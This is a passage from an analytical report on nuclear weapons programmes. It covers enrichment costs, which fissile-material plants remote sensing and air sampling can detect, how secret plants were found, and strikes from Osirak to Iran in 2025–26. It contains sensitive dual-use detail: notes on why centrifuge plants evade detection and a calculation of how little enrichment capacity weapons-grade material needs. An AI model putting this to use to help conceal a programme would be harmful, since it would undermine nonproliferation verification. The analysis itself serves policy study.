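| South Africa | HEU | About 8 (1971–79) | Up to 300 at once on weapons, plus enrichment staff | $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion | Stumpf and *Nuclear Weapons Technology*; fair, but unclear what each total covers |
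| Pakistan | HEU | About 12 (1972 to mid-1980s) | No reliable figure | No official total | Histories of the programme; fair on dates, poor on cost |
| North Korea | Plutonium | 12 or fewer (1980–92) | No reliable figure | No official total | IAEA findings and American intelligence; uncertain on dates, poor on cost |
| Iran | HEU | 37 (1985–2022) | No reliable figure | No official total | IAEA reports; good on dates, poor on cost |

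The gaps matter because Pakistan, North Korea and Iran are better guides than the Manhattan Project to what a new programme might involve. Without their spending figures, claims that a bomb is cheap rely heavily on South Africa. The times also reflect more than technical difficulty. Iran's includes years when it accepted limits on enrichment, and its first significant quantity in the table is of uranium enriched to 60 percent.

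The gaps come from accounting as well as secrecy. A government can charge a plant to its civilian energy budget, and some plants really do serve both civilian and military purposes. The Y-Plant also made fuel for a research reactor and test fuel for Koeberg, so any division of its cost is partly arbitrary.

Converting costs to dollars can also make a programme look cheap where wages are low or the state sets them, even if the programme takes many of the country's best engineers away from other work. This matters most for North Korea, whose official exchange rates poorly reflect what labour and materials are worth.

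Sanctions add costs that rarely appear in a programme's accounts. South African engineers had to develop a compressor seal they could not buy abroad. The United States cancelled fuel for the country's research reactor and kept the advance payment until 1981. It then refused to let the state power company ship its own enriched uranium to France, but still demanded payment for enriching it. Stumpf treats these as penalties for South Africa's nuclear policy, so one could reasonably count them as part of the bomb programme's cost. For Iran, lost oil sales have probably cost far more than the plants, even before counting the damage from bombing.

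Estimates also differ in whether they include failures. South Africa paid for a plutonium reactor project that it abandoned and for new weapons laboratories that were only just ready when the programme ended. A total of South Africa's spending should include both, but a country copying only the successful parts would not need to pay for them.

### Weapons-scale and commercial plants

South Africa used the same enrichment process at two very different scales. Its second plant, the Z-Plant, was built to supply the Koeberg nuclear power station. It had a capacity of 300,000 SWU a year, 20 to 30 times the design capacity of the first plant, the Y-Plant. Auf der Heyde calculates that the Z-Plant cost about R343 million a year to run and earned only R67 million. It closed in March 1995 because it could not compete in an oversupplied market.

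The Y-Plant was inefficient too, but its HEU did not have to compete on price. Its capacity of about 10,000 SWU a year was roughly enough to make HEU for one South African bomb annually, but it never sustained that rate because it also produced reactor fuel. Commercial plants have to supply reactors cheaply year after year, so companies build them large, and the largest can do several million SWU a year. The Office of Technology Assessment judged that many commercial enrichment plants could make HEU for hundreds of weapons a year if their owners reconfigured them.

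Even a new plant for a specialised fuel is large by weapons standards. Urenco plans a plant at Capenhurst in England to make up to 10 tonnes a year of uranium enriched to as much as 20 percent by 2031, with £196 million from the British government, according to Engineering News' *Nuclear fuel facility, UK*. If the plant started from natural uranium, producing that much would take about 380,000 SWU a year, or 70 times the work needed for one significant quantity of HEU.

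The contrast is at least as great in reprocessing. Japan's unfinished plant at Rokkasho is meant to separate hundreds of times as much plutonium a year as a 40-megawatt research reactor makes. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that even a pilot-scale reprocessing plant can separate enough for weapons. Commercial operators also have to satisfy regulators and protect their staff for decades. A weapons programme may not meet the same standards, and *Nuclear Weapons Technology* mentions the suggestion that a government could relax safety if it considered its technicians "expendable". The price of a commercial plant is therefore a poor guide to what a few bombs' worth of material would cost.

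### Whether cost still stops a state

Cost alone probably no longer stops a government with a reasonable industrial base. ISIS judged that South Africa's programme took only a tiny fraction of the defence budget. Kemp estimated that a small centrifuge plant would cost even less, at $20 million, though he assumed a team that could make the machines work. A very poor state might still find the money hard to raise, especially the foreign currency for imports.

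Cost can still limit what a programme attempts. In September 1985 President P. W. Botha capped South Africa's arsenal at seven weapons and stopped the plutonium work, after recognising that costs could rise sharply. An Armscor official thought even a R12 million test building might be too expensive.

A larger budget might not have saved South Africa much time. ISIS reports that the Y-Plant had enough money to deal with its technical problems, yet it took eight years to make the HEU for one bomb and then produced no more for almost two years. Centrifuges can shorten the work, but Pakistan and Iran still needed more than a decade.

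South Africa's programme was cheap, but its enrichment plant, the Y-Plant, was hard to hide. Armscor kept its bomb factory secret for years by putting it inside a vehicle-testing ground. The government could not conceal the Y-Plant and announced it in 1970 as a civilian project, but many outsiders suspected its purpose. Dieter Gerhardt, a South African naval officer who spied for Moscow, later said that in 1976 Soviet officials had raised with the Americans the possibility of attacking the plant. A modern centrifuge plant would be both cheaper and harder to spot, so lower costs need not bring a greater risk of discovery.

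Stumpf argues that American fuel cut-offs pushed South Africa towards the bomb and deprived Washington of what little influence it had. He had an interest in defending the programme, but the cut-offs clearly did not stop it. De Klerk ended the programme after Cuban troops had begun to leave Angola. By then South Africa had already paid for the plants, and the weapons had become an obstacle to ending its isolation.

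## Which production plants can be detected

Outsiders are most likely to discover a weapons programme by detecting the plants that make its fissile material. In MIT News' *Explained*, Scott Kemp says that assembling a weapon is nearly impossible to detect, whereas making the material is a major operation that takes many people and a lot of time. Some types of plant are easier to detect than others.

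### Signals from each type of plant

The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Global Fissile Material Report 2007* rates each type of plant by whether satellites or air samples can reveal it. This table largely follows those ratings and adds rough ranges.

| Plant | Heat | Buildings | Gases and particles | How far the signal carries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Production reactor | High once running | Often recognisable, for example by cooling towers | Radioactive xenon and krypton | Visible from orbit |
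| Reprocessing plant | Not distinctive | Long, with thick walls; easiest to recognise during construction | Krypton-85 | Tens of kilometres, or over 100 for a large output |
| Gaseous diffusion plant | Very high | Huge | Some uranium particles | Visible from orbit |
| Calutron plant | High | Not distinctive | Uranium particles | Heat visible from orbit; particles only near the site |
| Conversion plant | Not distinctive | Not distinctive | Small amounts of a uranium-fluorine compound | Unknown, for lack of a suitable detector |
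| Centrifuge plant | Low | Like other industrial buildings | Almost none | A few kilometres at most |

Reactors are easy to find because making plutonium releases so much heat. A reactor makes about one gram of plutonium per megawatt-day of heat, so one that makes 8 kg a year gives off about 22 megawatts on average. Satellites with infrared sensors can spot the warm water it discharges into a river or the sea. A reactor that hasn't started up gives off no such heat, so analysts have to recognise the building.

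A gaseous diffusion plant needs about 10,000 watts per square metre to run its compressors, according to Physics Today. Kemp, quoted by Milan, writes that by 1945 the diffusion plant at Oak Ridge used nearly three times as much electricity as the city of Detroit. A centrifuge plant uses about 160 watts per square metre, about as much as an average food-service business, so it does not stand out in infrared images. At that rate, a weapons-scale plant of 3,000 square metres would use about half a megawatt.

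### Why centrifuge emissions do not carry

Most of the pipes in a centrifuge plant run below atmospheric pressure, so a leak mainly lets air in and very little uranium hexafluoride gets out. The radioactivity in the exhaust air from Urenco's plant at Gronau in Germany is equivalent to 2 grams of natural uranium a year, and most of that was already in the local air before the ventilation system drew it in. At the site fence, the uranium concentration is no higher than elsewhere in the region.

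Soil and dust everywhere contain uranium, so an instrument that measures only total uranium can distinguish a plant's emissions from the background only near the plant. Physics Today concludes that detection is impossible beyond a few kilometres. Air samples might therefore help to check a suspected building, but they are impractical for finding a plant whose location is unknown.

Uranyl fluoride particles are a more specific signal, because the compound comes only from uranium processing, and they might travel further. They form when escaped uranium hexafluoride reacts with moisture in the air. Kemp (2008), in *Initial Analysis of the Detectability of UO2F2 Aerosols Produced by UF6*, proposed looking for these particles from conversion plants, which supply the gas for centrifuges. Conversion plants operate at high pressure and leak more than centrifuge plants. The International Panel on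 Fissile Materials estimates that a modern conversion plant releases about 20 grams of uranium while processing the roughly 6 tonnes needed for one weapon, or about three parts in a million.

Nobody had built a detector for this purpose in 2007, and in 2018 Kemp was still only proposing one, a cheap solar-powered box that countries could install in large numbers. After a detection, analysts would use weather data to trace the particles back, ideally to a few buildings. Kemp was less hopeful in his 2016 review of the field, *Environmental Detection of Clandestine Nuclear Weapon Programs*. He found that nobody had deployed a robust detection system, and he expected long-term verification to need other methods.

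### Krypton-85 from reprocessing

Reprocessing releases a much better tracer, krypton-85. This gas forms when uranium splits, and it stays in the fuel until workers cut the fuel open and dissolve it. Krypton is a noble gas and hardly reacts with anything, so the filters that catch most other radioactive substances do not stop it, and rain does not wash it out of the air. With a half-life of 10.8 years, krypton-85 lasts long enough to travel around the world.

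*Remote detection of undeclared reprocessing* (Schoeppner, 2018) explains how laboratories measure krypton-85 in air. Staff remove water vapour and carbon dioxide from an air sample and pump the rest through charcoal chilled with liquid nitrogen, which holds the krypton. They then warm the charcoal, collect the gas and count its radioactive decays. The usual method needs at least 200 litres of air, but newer instruments that trap and count single atoms need only a litre or two.

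Krypton-85 worked well early in the Cold War, when there was little of it in the air. British aircraft collected samples over the Soviet Union for a joint effort with the United States to estimate Soviet plutonium production. In the 1980s, independent scientists estimated the whole Soviet stockpile from the krypton-85 in the northern hemisphere, after subtracting the American share.

Since then, civilian reprocessing has added much more. Schöppner, Walker and Glaser (2015) put the background at about 1.5 becquerels (decays per second) per cubic metre of air in the northern hemisphere and 1.3 in the southern. Laboratories can measure concentrations at least a hundred times lower. The main difficulty is telling whether a small rise comes from an unknown plant or a known one, because plumes from known plants travel far. Those from La Hague in France regularly reach Freiburg in Germany, 735 km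 away.

#### Trials near known plants

Between 1985 and 1988, researchers took weekly air samples around a pilot reprocessing plant at Karlsruhe in Germany. When the plant was separating about 4 kg of plutonium a week, they detected its emissions in 80 to 90 percent of samples taken less than 1 km away, 70 percent at 5 km, 40 percent at 39 km and 15 percent at 130 km. Up to 5 percent of the detections were false alarms, probably because of French or British plumes.

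In Japan, a station 60 km from the Tokai pilot plant recorded peaks that matched the plant's larger releases, and none during the three years the plant was closed. Conditions for detection were unusually good because no other reprocessing plant was running in the region.

Krypton-85 is therefore useful for checking that a known plant has stopped. Schoeppner estimates that two or three stations downwind would be enough at Dimona or Yongbyon. In the 1990s, Russia's embassy in Pyongyang housed CIA detection equipment, presumably to measure krypton-85 from Yongbyon, about 100 km away. Schoeppner calculates that a detector in Pyongyang would pick up reprocessing on about 15 percent of the days when the plant released gas, assuming it separated one significant quantity every two months.

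#### Searching for an unknown plant

A search for an unknown plant has to cover a whole country. About 40 stations are enough to watch the world for the radioactive xenon from a nuclear test, but Europe alone would need hundreds to detect secret reprocessing. Schoeppner suggests taking air samples at random places instead. A plant separating one significant quantity a month would create a detectable plume of about 23,000 square kilometres. In a search area of 10 million square kilometres, roughly the size of the United States, each sample has a 0.23 percent chance of landing in the plume. With 50 samples a day for 30 days, the chance that at least one does is

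1 − (1 − 0.0023)^1,500 ≈ 0.97

Schoeppner's fuller calculation gives a 90 percent chance of detection. The chance is about 50 percent for a plant that takes a year to separate the same amount.

Schoeppner and Glaser were more cautious in an earlier paper, *Present and future potential of krypton-85 for the detection of clandestine reprocessing* (2016). They thought that only plants separating at least one significant quantity a week could be detected at a feasible cost. Whether 50 samples a day is feasible depends partly on money, and nobody has tried sampling on this scale. In Europe, plumes from civilian plants make the method virtually useless.

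Civilian reprocessing makes secret plants harder to find, as well as adding to the stock of separated plutonium. If all reprocessing stopped, the number of samples needed to find them would fall by 60 percent after ten years and about 90 percent after thirty. Britain ended its reprocessing in 2022, but France continues.

### How five secret plants came to light

| Plant | Work began | Became known | What gave it away |
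| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Iraq's calutrons | About 1982 | 1991 | A defector, then inspectors after the Gulf War |
| Natanz, Iran | 1985 (programme); about 2000 (site) | August 2002 | An Iranian opposition group |
| Al Kibar, Syria | About 2001 | 2007 | Photographs from inside, obtained by Israeli intelligence |
| Fordow, Iran | About 2006 | September 2009 | American, British and French intelligence |
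| Centrifuge hall at Yongbyon, North Korea | 2009 | November 2010 | North Korea showed it to visitors |

**Iraq** belonged to the NPT, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear research centre to check its declared material, but they did not find the calutrons. After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare its nuclear facilities, but Iraq left out the enrichment programme. An Iraqi engineer who had defected told the Americans about it. In June 1991 inspectors photographed trucks carrying calutron parts away from a military site while Iraqi guards fired warning shots, and Iraq admitted to the programme the next month. Infrared satellites can in principle detect a calutron plant, but only a few of Iraq's machines were running, and analysts had little reason to look for a method that the United States had given up in the 1940s.

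Satellites could photograph the building work at Natanz but could not establish its purpose. Iran's programme had been secret for more than 15 years when an opposition group named the site. Iran argued that it had not yet been obliged to declare the plant, because its safeguards agreement at the time required it to do so only 180 days before nuclear material arrived.

American analysts had noticed the building at Al Kibar in Syria by 2006 but could not tell what it was. Photographs later showed that it was a reactor, which Israel destroyed in September 2007. The reactor had never operated, so there was no heat or radioactive gas to detect. Schoeppner points out that nobody has identified the reprocessing plant that would have extracted its plutonium. Syria may not have built one, or the plant may have escaped notice.

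Western intelligence agencies had watched the tunnels at Fordow for some time before Iran wrote to the IAEA about the plant on 21 September 2009. Iran apparently wrote because it had learned that the plant was no longer secret. The American, British and French leaders announced the discovery four days later, but their governments have not fully explained how they found the plant.

After expelling inspectors in April 2009, **North Korea** built its centrifuge hall at Yongbyon, a site that satellites photographed constantly. Outsiders had suspected an enrichment programme for years. In 2008 Physics Today mentioned reports of highly enriched uranium traces on North Korean documents, but no evidence of a plant had emerged. Visitors in 2010 were told that the hall held 2,000 centrifuges.

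Most of these discoveries came years after work began but, except perhaps at Yongbyon, before the plant had produced a significant quantity. That left other governments time to act. The discovery in Iraq, however, depended on a war that began for other reasons.

### Spies, defectors and purchases

The public record does not credit a heat sensor or an air sample with the discovery in any of the five cases. Satellite images helped at several sites, mostly after analysts had another reason to look. Kemp said in 2018 that the most powerful insights into Iran's programme had come from traditional intelligence, not IAEA inspections.

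The National Research Council's *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005) judged human sources the surest way to find hidden stores of weapons and fissile material. It noted that even secretive governments such as Iraq's and North Korea's had suffered high-level defections. In 1986 the technician Mordechai Vanunu told a British newspaper about Israel's work at Dimona. To encourage such disclosures, the council favoured laws that would require people to report violations and protect them from prosecution. A production plant employs more people than a storage site, so it should be more exposed to leaks.

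Purchases can reveal a centrifuge programme that cannot be detected from its emissions, but they are less reliable evidence once a state makes its own parts. According to MIT News, Kemp and the security consultant Joshua Pollack searched public sources and found evidence that North Korea may have learned to make centrifuge equipment domestically.

Human and procurement intelligence can also be wrong. In 2002 most American intelligence agencies judged that aluminium tubes ordered by Iraq were for centrifuges, but they were for rockets. North Korea's orders for similar tubes, by contrast, were a real clue to its centrifuge work. Defectors and opposition groups also have their own reasons for making accusations. Inspectors are therefore needed to check tips, even about plants they could not have found themselves.

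### Environmental sampling and access

The IAEA's most effective sampling method requires inspectors to be on site. They wipe surfaces with a cloth, and a laboratory examines the particles the cloth picks up. The isotopes can reveal undeclared HEU or plutonium, and sometimes the material's age. Workers and equipment carry particles from place to place, so a sample from one building can reveal work done in another. At Natanz, traces of HEU suggested that some of Iran's equipment had come from abroad.

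The agency first used environmental sampling in Iraq after the Gulf War, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Environmental Monitoring for Nuclear Safeguards*. It then used the method in South Africa and in North Korea, where the results helped inspectors find undeclared plutonium separation.

Iraq's programme also led to the Additional Protocol of 1997, which lets inspectors take samples at places beyond the declared plants. It also provides for wide-area sampling, in which inspectors would collect air, water, soil or vegetation across a region to look for undeclared activity. *Nuclear Monitoring and Verification Without Onsite Access* (Glaser and Niemeyer, 2021) reports that the IAEA does not use wide-area sampling, which its Board of Governors would first have to approve. The paper cites an IAEA study which found that air samples were the most promising, that reprocessing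 would be among the easiest activities to detect and that centrifuge enrichment would be the hardest.

While Iran applied the Additional Protocol under the 2015 nuclear deal, inspectors made at least 60 visits to places outside its declared programme in little more than two years. When Iran stopped applying it in February 2021, inspectors lost the right to make such visits and could no longer keep track of how many centrifuges Iran was making. A small secret plant would need centrifuges, and an accurate count would show if any were missing. In June 2025 Iran announced another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, but the bombing of its nuclear sites began that month before inspectors had seen it.

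Kemp argues that a government has an interest in accepting a visit after a tip unless it has something to hide, because others will presume the worst if it refuses. Refusal can still leave a case unresolved for years. Syria let inspectors visit the bombed site at Al Kibar once, in June 2008, and they found particles of processed uranium. Syria then refused them further access, and the IAEA did not conclude until May 2011 that the building had very probably been a reactor.

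### Detection today

The clearest improvement in detection comes from better satellites. The National Academies' *Nuclear Proliferation and Arms Control Monitoring, Detection, and Verification* (2023) finds that commercial images now show details as small as about 30 cm, and that more frequent images make changes easier to follow. Such images can help analysts discover unknown sites.

This has begun to affect centrifuge plants, which the panel treated as invisible to satellites in its 2007 ratings. In 2018, the Institute for Science and International Security (2018), or ISIS, was still unsure whether the suspected North Korean plant at Kangson enriched uranium. By 2025 the IAEA could compare the new building at Yongbyon with Kangson. Satellites are therefore more useful when a state repeats a design that analysts already know. A first plant in a country with no known programme remains much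 harder to recognise.

Other findings by the National Academies are less encouraging. The IAEA's resources have stayed flat while its work has grown, so inspections may become less frequent and less thorough unless methods improve. Existing methods suit traditional reactors, centrifuge plants and reprocessing plants, but methods for newer reactor designs and enrichment techniques need more development. Wide-area sampling still lacks basic data on background levels. The National Academies' *U.S. Should Make Monitoring and Detecting Nuclear Threats a Higher National Priority* (2021) had already called for better environmental sampling to detect undeclared activity.

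In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, Allison and Herzog (2025) believe that detection is still ahead of concealment but worry that AI could change this. Their model starts detection at a score of 50 and concealment at 20. They chose these numbers to reflect expert consensus, so the model illustrates that judgement but doesn't test it. There is better support for their claim that detection has tended to improve in bursts after crises, such as the one over Iraq.

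Expert consensus rests on a biased record, because it includes only plants that somebody found and made public. The delays in the five cases provide no information about undiscovered plants, and intelligence agencies may know of plants that they have not disclosed. No country without a suspected programme has tested a nuclear weapon in recent decades, which is somewhat reassuring. But a state can build weapons without testing them, as South Africa did, and a government that wants only the option of a bomb may leave its HEU in storage.

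## Military strikes on production plants

A government that finds a rival's secret plant can try to destroy it. Production plants are the part of a weapons programme most open to attack because they stay in one place and take years and a lot of money to replace, whereas engineers can copy a bomb design in minutes. The ideal target is a facility on which the rest of the programme depends, which Fuhrmann calls a chokepoint in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*.

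During the Second World War, the Allies repeatedly targeted a plant in occupied Norway that made heavy water for Germany's nuclear project. A British commando raid failed in 1942. In November 1943, aircraft dropped hundreds of bombs on the plant but set production back by only a few months. Germany then tried to ship its heavy water home, and saboteurs sank the ferry carrying it. Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 when attackers targeted nuclear facilities or materials in countries without nuclear weapons, mostly during wars.

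### Osirak, 1981

In the mid-1970s Iraq asked France for a reactor that could have made enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year. France refused, but in 1975 it agreed to supply a research reactor, usually called Osirak. Iraq belonged to the NPT, so the reactor would operate under IAEA inspection. Saddam Hussein, then vice-president, nevertheless called the purchase the first real step towards an Arab atomic weapon.

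Israeli aircraft destroyed the Osirak reactor on 7 June 1981, before it had started up. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. According to the CIA's *The Iraqi Nuclear Program* (1983), the bombs wrecked the containment vessel and the control room, but many underground components suffered little or no damage. The CIA thought France could rebuild the reactor in one to three years, but France eventually declined.

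How much this mattered depends partly on how much plutonium Osirak could have made. In *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, Reiter collects estimates that differ by a factor of 25. The highest comes from Jeremy Tamsett, whose defence of the raid Reiter considers the best argued.

| Estimate by | Plutonium a year | Time to one significant quantity |
| --- | --- | --- |
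| CIA | 1 kg | 8 years |
| Iraqi scientists | 2 kg | 4 years |
| France | 4 kg | 2 years |
| Israel | 8 kg | 1 year |
| Tamsett | 25 kg | 4 months |

Tamsett's figure is about what the rule of one gram per megawatt-day gives for a 70-megawatt reactor running at full power every day of the year. But that rule is for reactors that burn natural uranium. The fuel France first supplied for Osirak was 93 percent uranium-235, so it contained very little of the uranium-238 that turns into plutonium. Iraq would have had to put extra uranium into the reactor, and the CIA thought that inspectors or the French would detect any large-scale attempt. The lower estimates are therefore more plausible.

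### Did the raid buy time?

Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, estimated in 2002 that the raid had delayed Iraq by as much as 15 years. Kenneth Pollack, who had worked on the US National Security Council, was more cautious. He accepted that the raid only set the programme back, but argued that this was enough to keep Saddam from having a bomb by the 1991 Gulf War, after which sanctions and inspections stopped him for good. Tamsett adds that losing the reactor forced Iraq to switch to enrichment, which proved too difficult. *The Begin Doctrine*, from the Israeli research institute INSS, likewise maintains that the strikes on Iraq and Syria caused much longer delays than technical problems would have.

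Reiter replies that Iraq was unlikely to get a bomb from Osirak anyway. French technicians were always working at the site and filed daily reports. Making enough plutonium for one weapon would have meant moving highly radioactive uranium rods in or out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times. It would also have used much more fuel than research did, and France could have stopped supplying that fuel.

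IAEA inspectors missed the calutron work at Tuwaitha, the nuclear centre where Osirak was located. Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb* describes numerous buildings there for research on calutrons and gaseous diffusion, whose staff were well aware of what had happened to Osirak. However, undeclared work in other buildings is much easier to overlook than misuse of a reactor where many French engineers worked. A stronger reason to doubt that such misuse would have been detected is that Iraq had agreed to accept the French technicians only until 1989.

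#### The programme that followed

*Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) finds, using new Iraqi sources, that the raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor triggered a secret weapons programme where none had existed, but also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route. The programme was grossly inefficient, but a decade later it had brought Iraq to the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability. In the Belfer Center policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, Braut-Hegghammer adds that Iraq wanted experience from Osirak in case it later acquired a more suitable reactor without inspectors, and had not meant to make plutonium for weapons there.

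Reiter dates the weapons programme earlier, writing that in December 1979 Saddam ordered his scientists to build a bomb. This claim comes from the memoir of Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi physicist whose co-author later decided that he had begun to exaggerate. But few dispute that the effort grew after the raid. In September 1981 Saddam freed Jafar Dhia Jafar, Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, from detention and told him to build a weapon in secret. According to figures Reiter cites, the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion.

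The raid was probably only one of the reasons for this growth. Iraq had been at war with Iran since September 1980, which gave Saddam another reason to want a bomb.

In June 1983 *The Iraqi Nuclear Program* reported no identifiable weapons programme. It judged that Iraq could not make the material for a bomb before the 1990s without significant new foreign help, and that even then it would depend critically on a foreign reactor. Iraq had already started work on calutrons, while the CIA was watching for another reactor. This somewhat supports Braut-Hegghammer's warning that a successful strike can give outsiders a false sense of security.

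Pollack's argument is weaker than it looks. At the CIA's rate, Osirak would have produced about 9 kg of plutonium by early 1991, and only if Iraq had escaped detection for nine years. Iraq still had several weapon design problems to solve in 1991, so it probably would not have had a bomb for the Gulf War even without the raid. But the former inspector David Albright estimated that the enrichment programme could have produced enough HEU for two bombs by 1995 and for three a year by 1997. Enrichment was slow, as Tamsett says, but the Gulf War interrupted it, and Israel could not have known in 1981 that Saddam would invade Kuwait.

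### Iraq, 1991

In the Gulf War, the United States and its allies bombed Iraq's nuclear sites for weeks. They heavily damaged some plants, including parts of Tuwaitha, but many bombs missed. According to the General Accounting Office, Congress's audit agency, wartime assessments concluded that the attackers had destroyed 16 of the 21 nuclear, biological and chemical sites on their list. However, the list left out plants that the planners did not know about.

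An enrichment plant at Zaafaraniyah was one of the sites that survived the 1991 bombing campaign. The United States fired cruise missiles at it in January 1993 to punish Iraq for obstructing inspectors. In 1998 the United States and Britain bombed Iraq again to reduce its ability to make unconventional weapons, but they seem to have hit only one site connected with the nuclear programme.

Iraq also kept its HEU, which France and the Soviet Union had supplied for research reactors. *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium*, by the Institute for Science and International Security, describes a "crash program" that Iraq began after invading Kuwait to turn this inspected material into a weapon. In 1983 the CIA had concluded that the raid on Osirak eliminated this option until Iraq rebuilt the reactor, but Iraq still had the uranium nine years later. After the war, inspectors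 given exceptional powers by the UN Security Council dismantled the production programme, and the IAEA had shipped the last of the HEU out of Iraq by February 1994.

### Al Kibar, 2007

Syria was building a reactor at Al Kibar with North Korean help. In 2007 the Israeli prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. Bush later wrote that the mission would have been militarily straightforward, but he refused because attacking a country without warning or a public justification would create "severe blowback". Israel carried out the strike itself that September, before the reactor had started operating. Few leaders criticised the raid. Syria bulldozed the remains, apparently to keep the IAEA from learning more.

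As far as outsiders know, Syria never tried to replace the reactor. It had relied on a foreign supplier and had only one main plant, and civil war broke out in 2011. The Islamic State later seized the surrounding region, so the raid may have kept the group from capturing a reactor and its fuel. The raid on Al Kibar is the clearest success among the strikes, although we can't know how long the delay would have lasted without the civil war.

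### What comparative studies find

*Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2011) examines 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007. It finds that peacetime strikes modestly delayed the target's programme. Wartime strikes achieved less, because bombs missed or the attackers did not know where the important plants were. Strikes worked best long before the target was close to a nuclear weapon, when international law offers the least justification for them.

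The finding about peacetime strikes rests on only two cases, Osirak in Iraq and Al Kibar in Syria, and scholars disagree about the first. Attacks that were considered or planned but never carried out offer a comparison. The Kennedy administration considered attacking China's nuclear plants in the early 1960s, and the Clinton administration considered attacking North Korea's in 1994. Egypt had plans to destroy Israel's Dimona reactor in 1967, and India called off a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant at the last minute in the 1980s. The Soviet Union proposed a joint attack on South Africa's Y-Plant. All five target countries ended up with nuclear weapons, while Iraq and Syria did not.

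This comparison is weaker evidence for bombing than it seems, because attackers tend to choose countries with small programmes and little ability to retaliate, which are less likely to get a bomb even if nobody attacks them. The United States held back from attacking China and North Korea partly because the military consequences looked too severe, and India held back because it feared international condemnation.

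Braut-Hegghammer suggests that the effect of a strike depends on how advanced the target's program is. A country with very little may find rebuilding too expensive. A country that already knows how to make fissile material can rebuild faster, and its leaders may conclude that they need a bomb to prevent another attack. Either outcome is possible for a country partway to making its own material. This hypothesis is based on very few cases. In 2011, Braut-Hegghammer placed Iran among the countries that already knew how to make fissile material.

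Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012), in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, also doubted that bombing Iran would work. Iran had spread its programme over several sites and might have other, undiscovered ones. It also had the trained people to rebuild and depended less on foreign suppliers than Iraq and Syria had.

### Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan, 2025

Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June by attacking three sites. Natanz had the largest enrichment plant, and Fordow had a smaller one inside a mountain. Isfahan had the conversion plant, other fuel facilities and a network of tunnels. All three were operating sites, whereas Osirak and Al Kibar had been unfinished reactors. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the 12-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged every Iranian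 enrichment plant except possibly one.

The exception is the Isfahan Fuel Enrichment Plant, which Iran had declared to the IAEA on 12 June. Inspectors were due to visit the next day, when the bombing started. Diplomats have said they believe the plant is in the tunnels, which the attackers also targeted.

Officials soon gave very different estimates of the delay. President Trump said the attacks had "obliterated" Iran's enrichment sites. A preliminary assessment by the US Defense Intelligence Agency, leaked two days after the American strikes, put the setback at a few months. The director of the CIA said Iran would need years to rebuild several key facilities, and in July a Pentagon spokesman estimated the delay at one to two years. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, thought Iran could have some centrifuges enriching uranium again within months.

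Some of these estimates are compatible because they measure different things. Rebuilding Natanz and Fordow could take years, while installing a few cascades in another building might take months. Politics probably influenced the public statements too, and the leaked assessment was early and made with low confidence. None of the estimates came from people who had inspected the damage inside the plants.

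### Why enriched uranium survives bombing

The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent when the attacks began. The agency had last verified the stock in May, at about 409 kg, and worked out the rest from Iran's production records. The estimated total contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities.

Destroying an enrichment plant does not undo the enrichment it has already done. Iran's stock of 60 percent enriched uranium represents about 55,000 SWU by the separative work formulas used earlier. Enriching all of it to 90 percent would take only about 1,300 SWU more, so a surviving plant with a small fraction of the former capacity would be enough. A plant with a capacity of 5,000 SWU a year could in theory produce the first significant quantity in nine days.

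An attacker who destroys a reactor before it starts up leaves the owner with no plutonium. Even after the reactor has run for a while, the owner still needs a working reprocessing plant to extract plutonium from the used fuel. Enriched uranium, by contrast, weighs little and is much less radioactive than used fuel, so its owner can store it away from the enrichment plant.

A centrifuge plant survives bombing better than a reactor because it consists of many small, identical machines. A workshop can make spares, and a partly damaged programme can restart with fewer machines. Inspectors lost count of Iran's centrifuges after February 2021, so nobody outside the country can say how many it had in storage in June 2025.

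Skilled people can also rebuild what they have built before. Israel evidently takes this seriously, since it killed at least 14 Iranian nuclear scientists in June 2025. It may also have killed three engineers who worked for Iraq's programme before 1981. Losing senior scientists probably slows a programme, especially if they had experience that nobody wrote down. But Iran has run centrifuges since 2006 and has trained many more people than Israel killed.

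The attacks still destroyed things that Iran would need for a bomb. They damaged a plant at Isfahan for turning enriched uranium into metal. The thousands of centrifuges at Natanz and Fordow had taken Iran almost twenty years to build and install, and without them it may be able to finish enriching the uranium it already has but would struggle to produce much more.

### A second war and no inspectors

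Before the attacks, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Natanz and Fordow and measured the stock of enriched uranium. In July 2025 Iran suspended cooperation with the agency. Inspectors later returned to some undamaged sites, including the Bushehr power station, but not to the bombed ones.

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026. In March, Grossi said the agency believed that a significant amount of Iran's most highly enriched uranium was in the tunnels at Isfahan. In November, Reuters still attributed the damage to the enrichment plants to the 2025 campaign, so the second war may have prolonged the loss of inspection more than it reduced Iran's ability to enrich uranium.

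In June, the Associated Press' *IAEA has been unable to inspect Iran's nuclear facilities hit in war* (2026) described a confidential report in which the IAEA said it had no information on the enriched uranium and could not carry out its safeguards duties. Later that month, Grossi insisted inspections were "going to happen", according to Euronews' *IAEA chief says inspections of Iran's nuclear sites 'going to happen'* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief pushes Iran for answers on bombed nuclear sites* quotes him calling communication with Tehran "broken".

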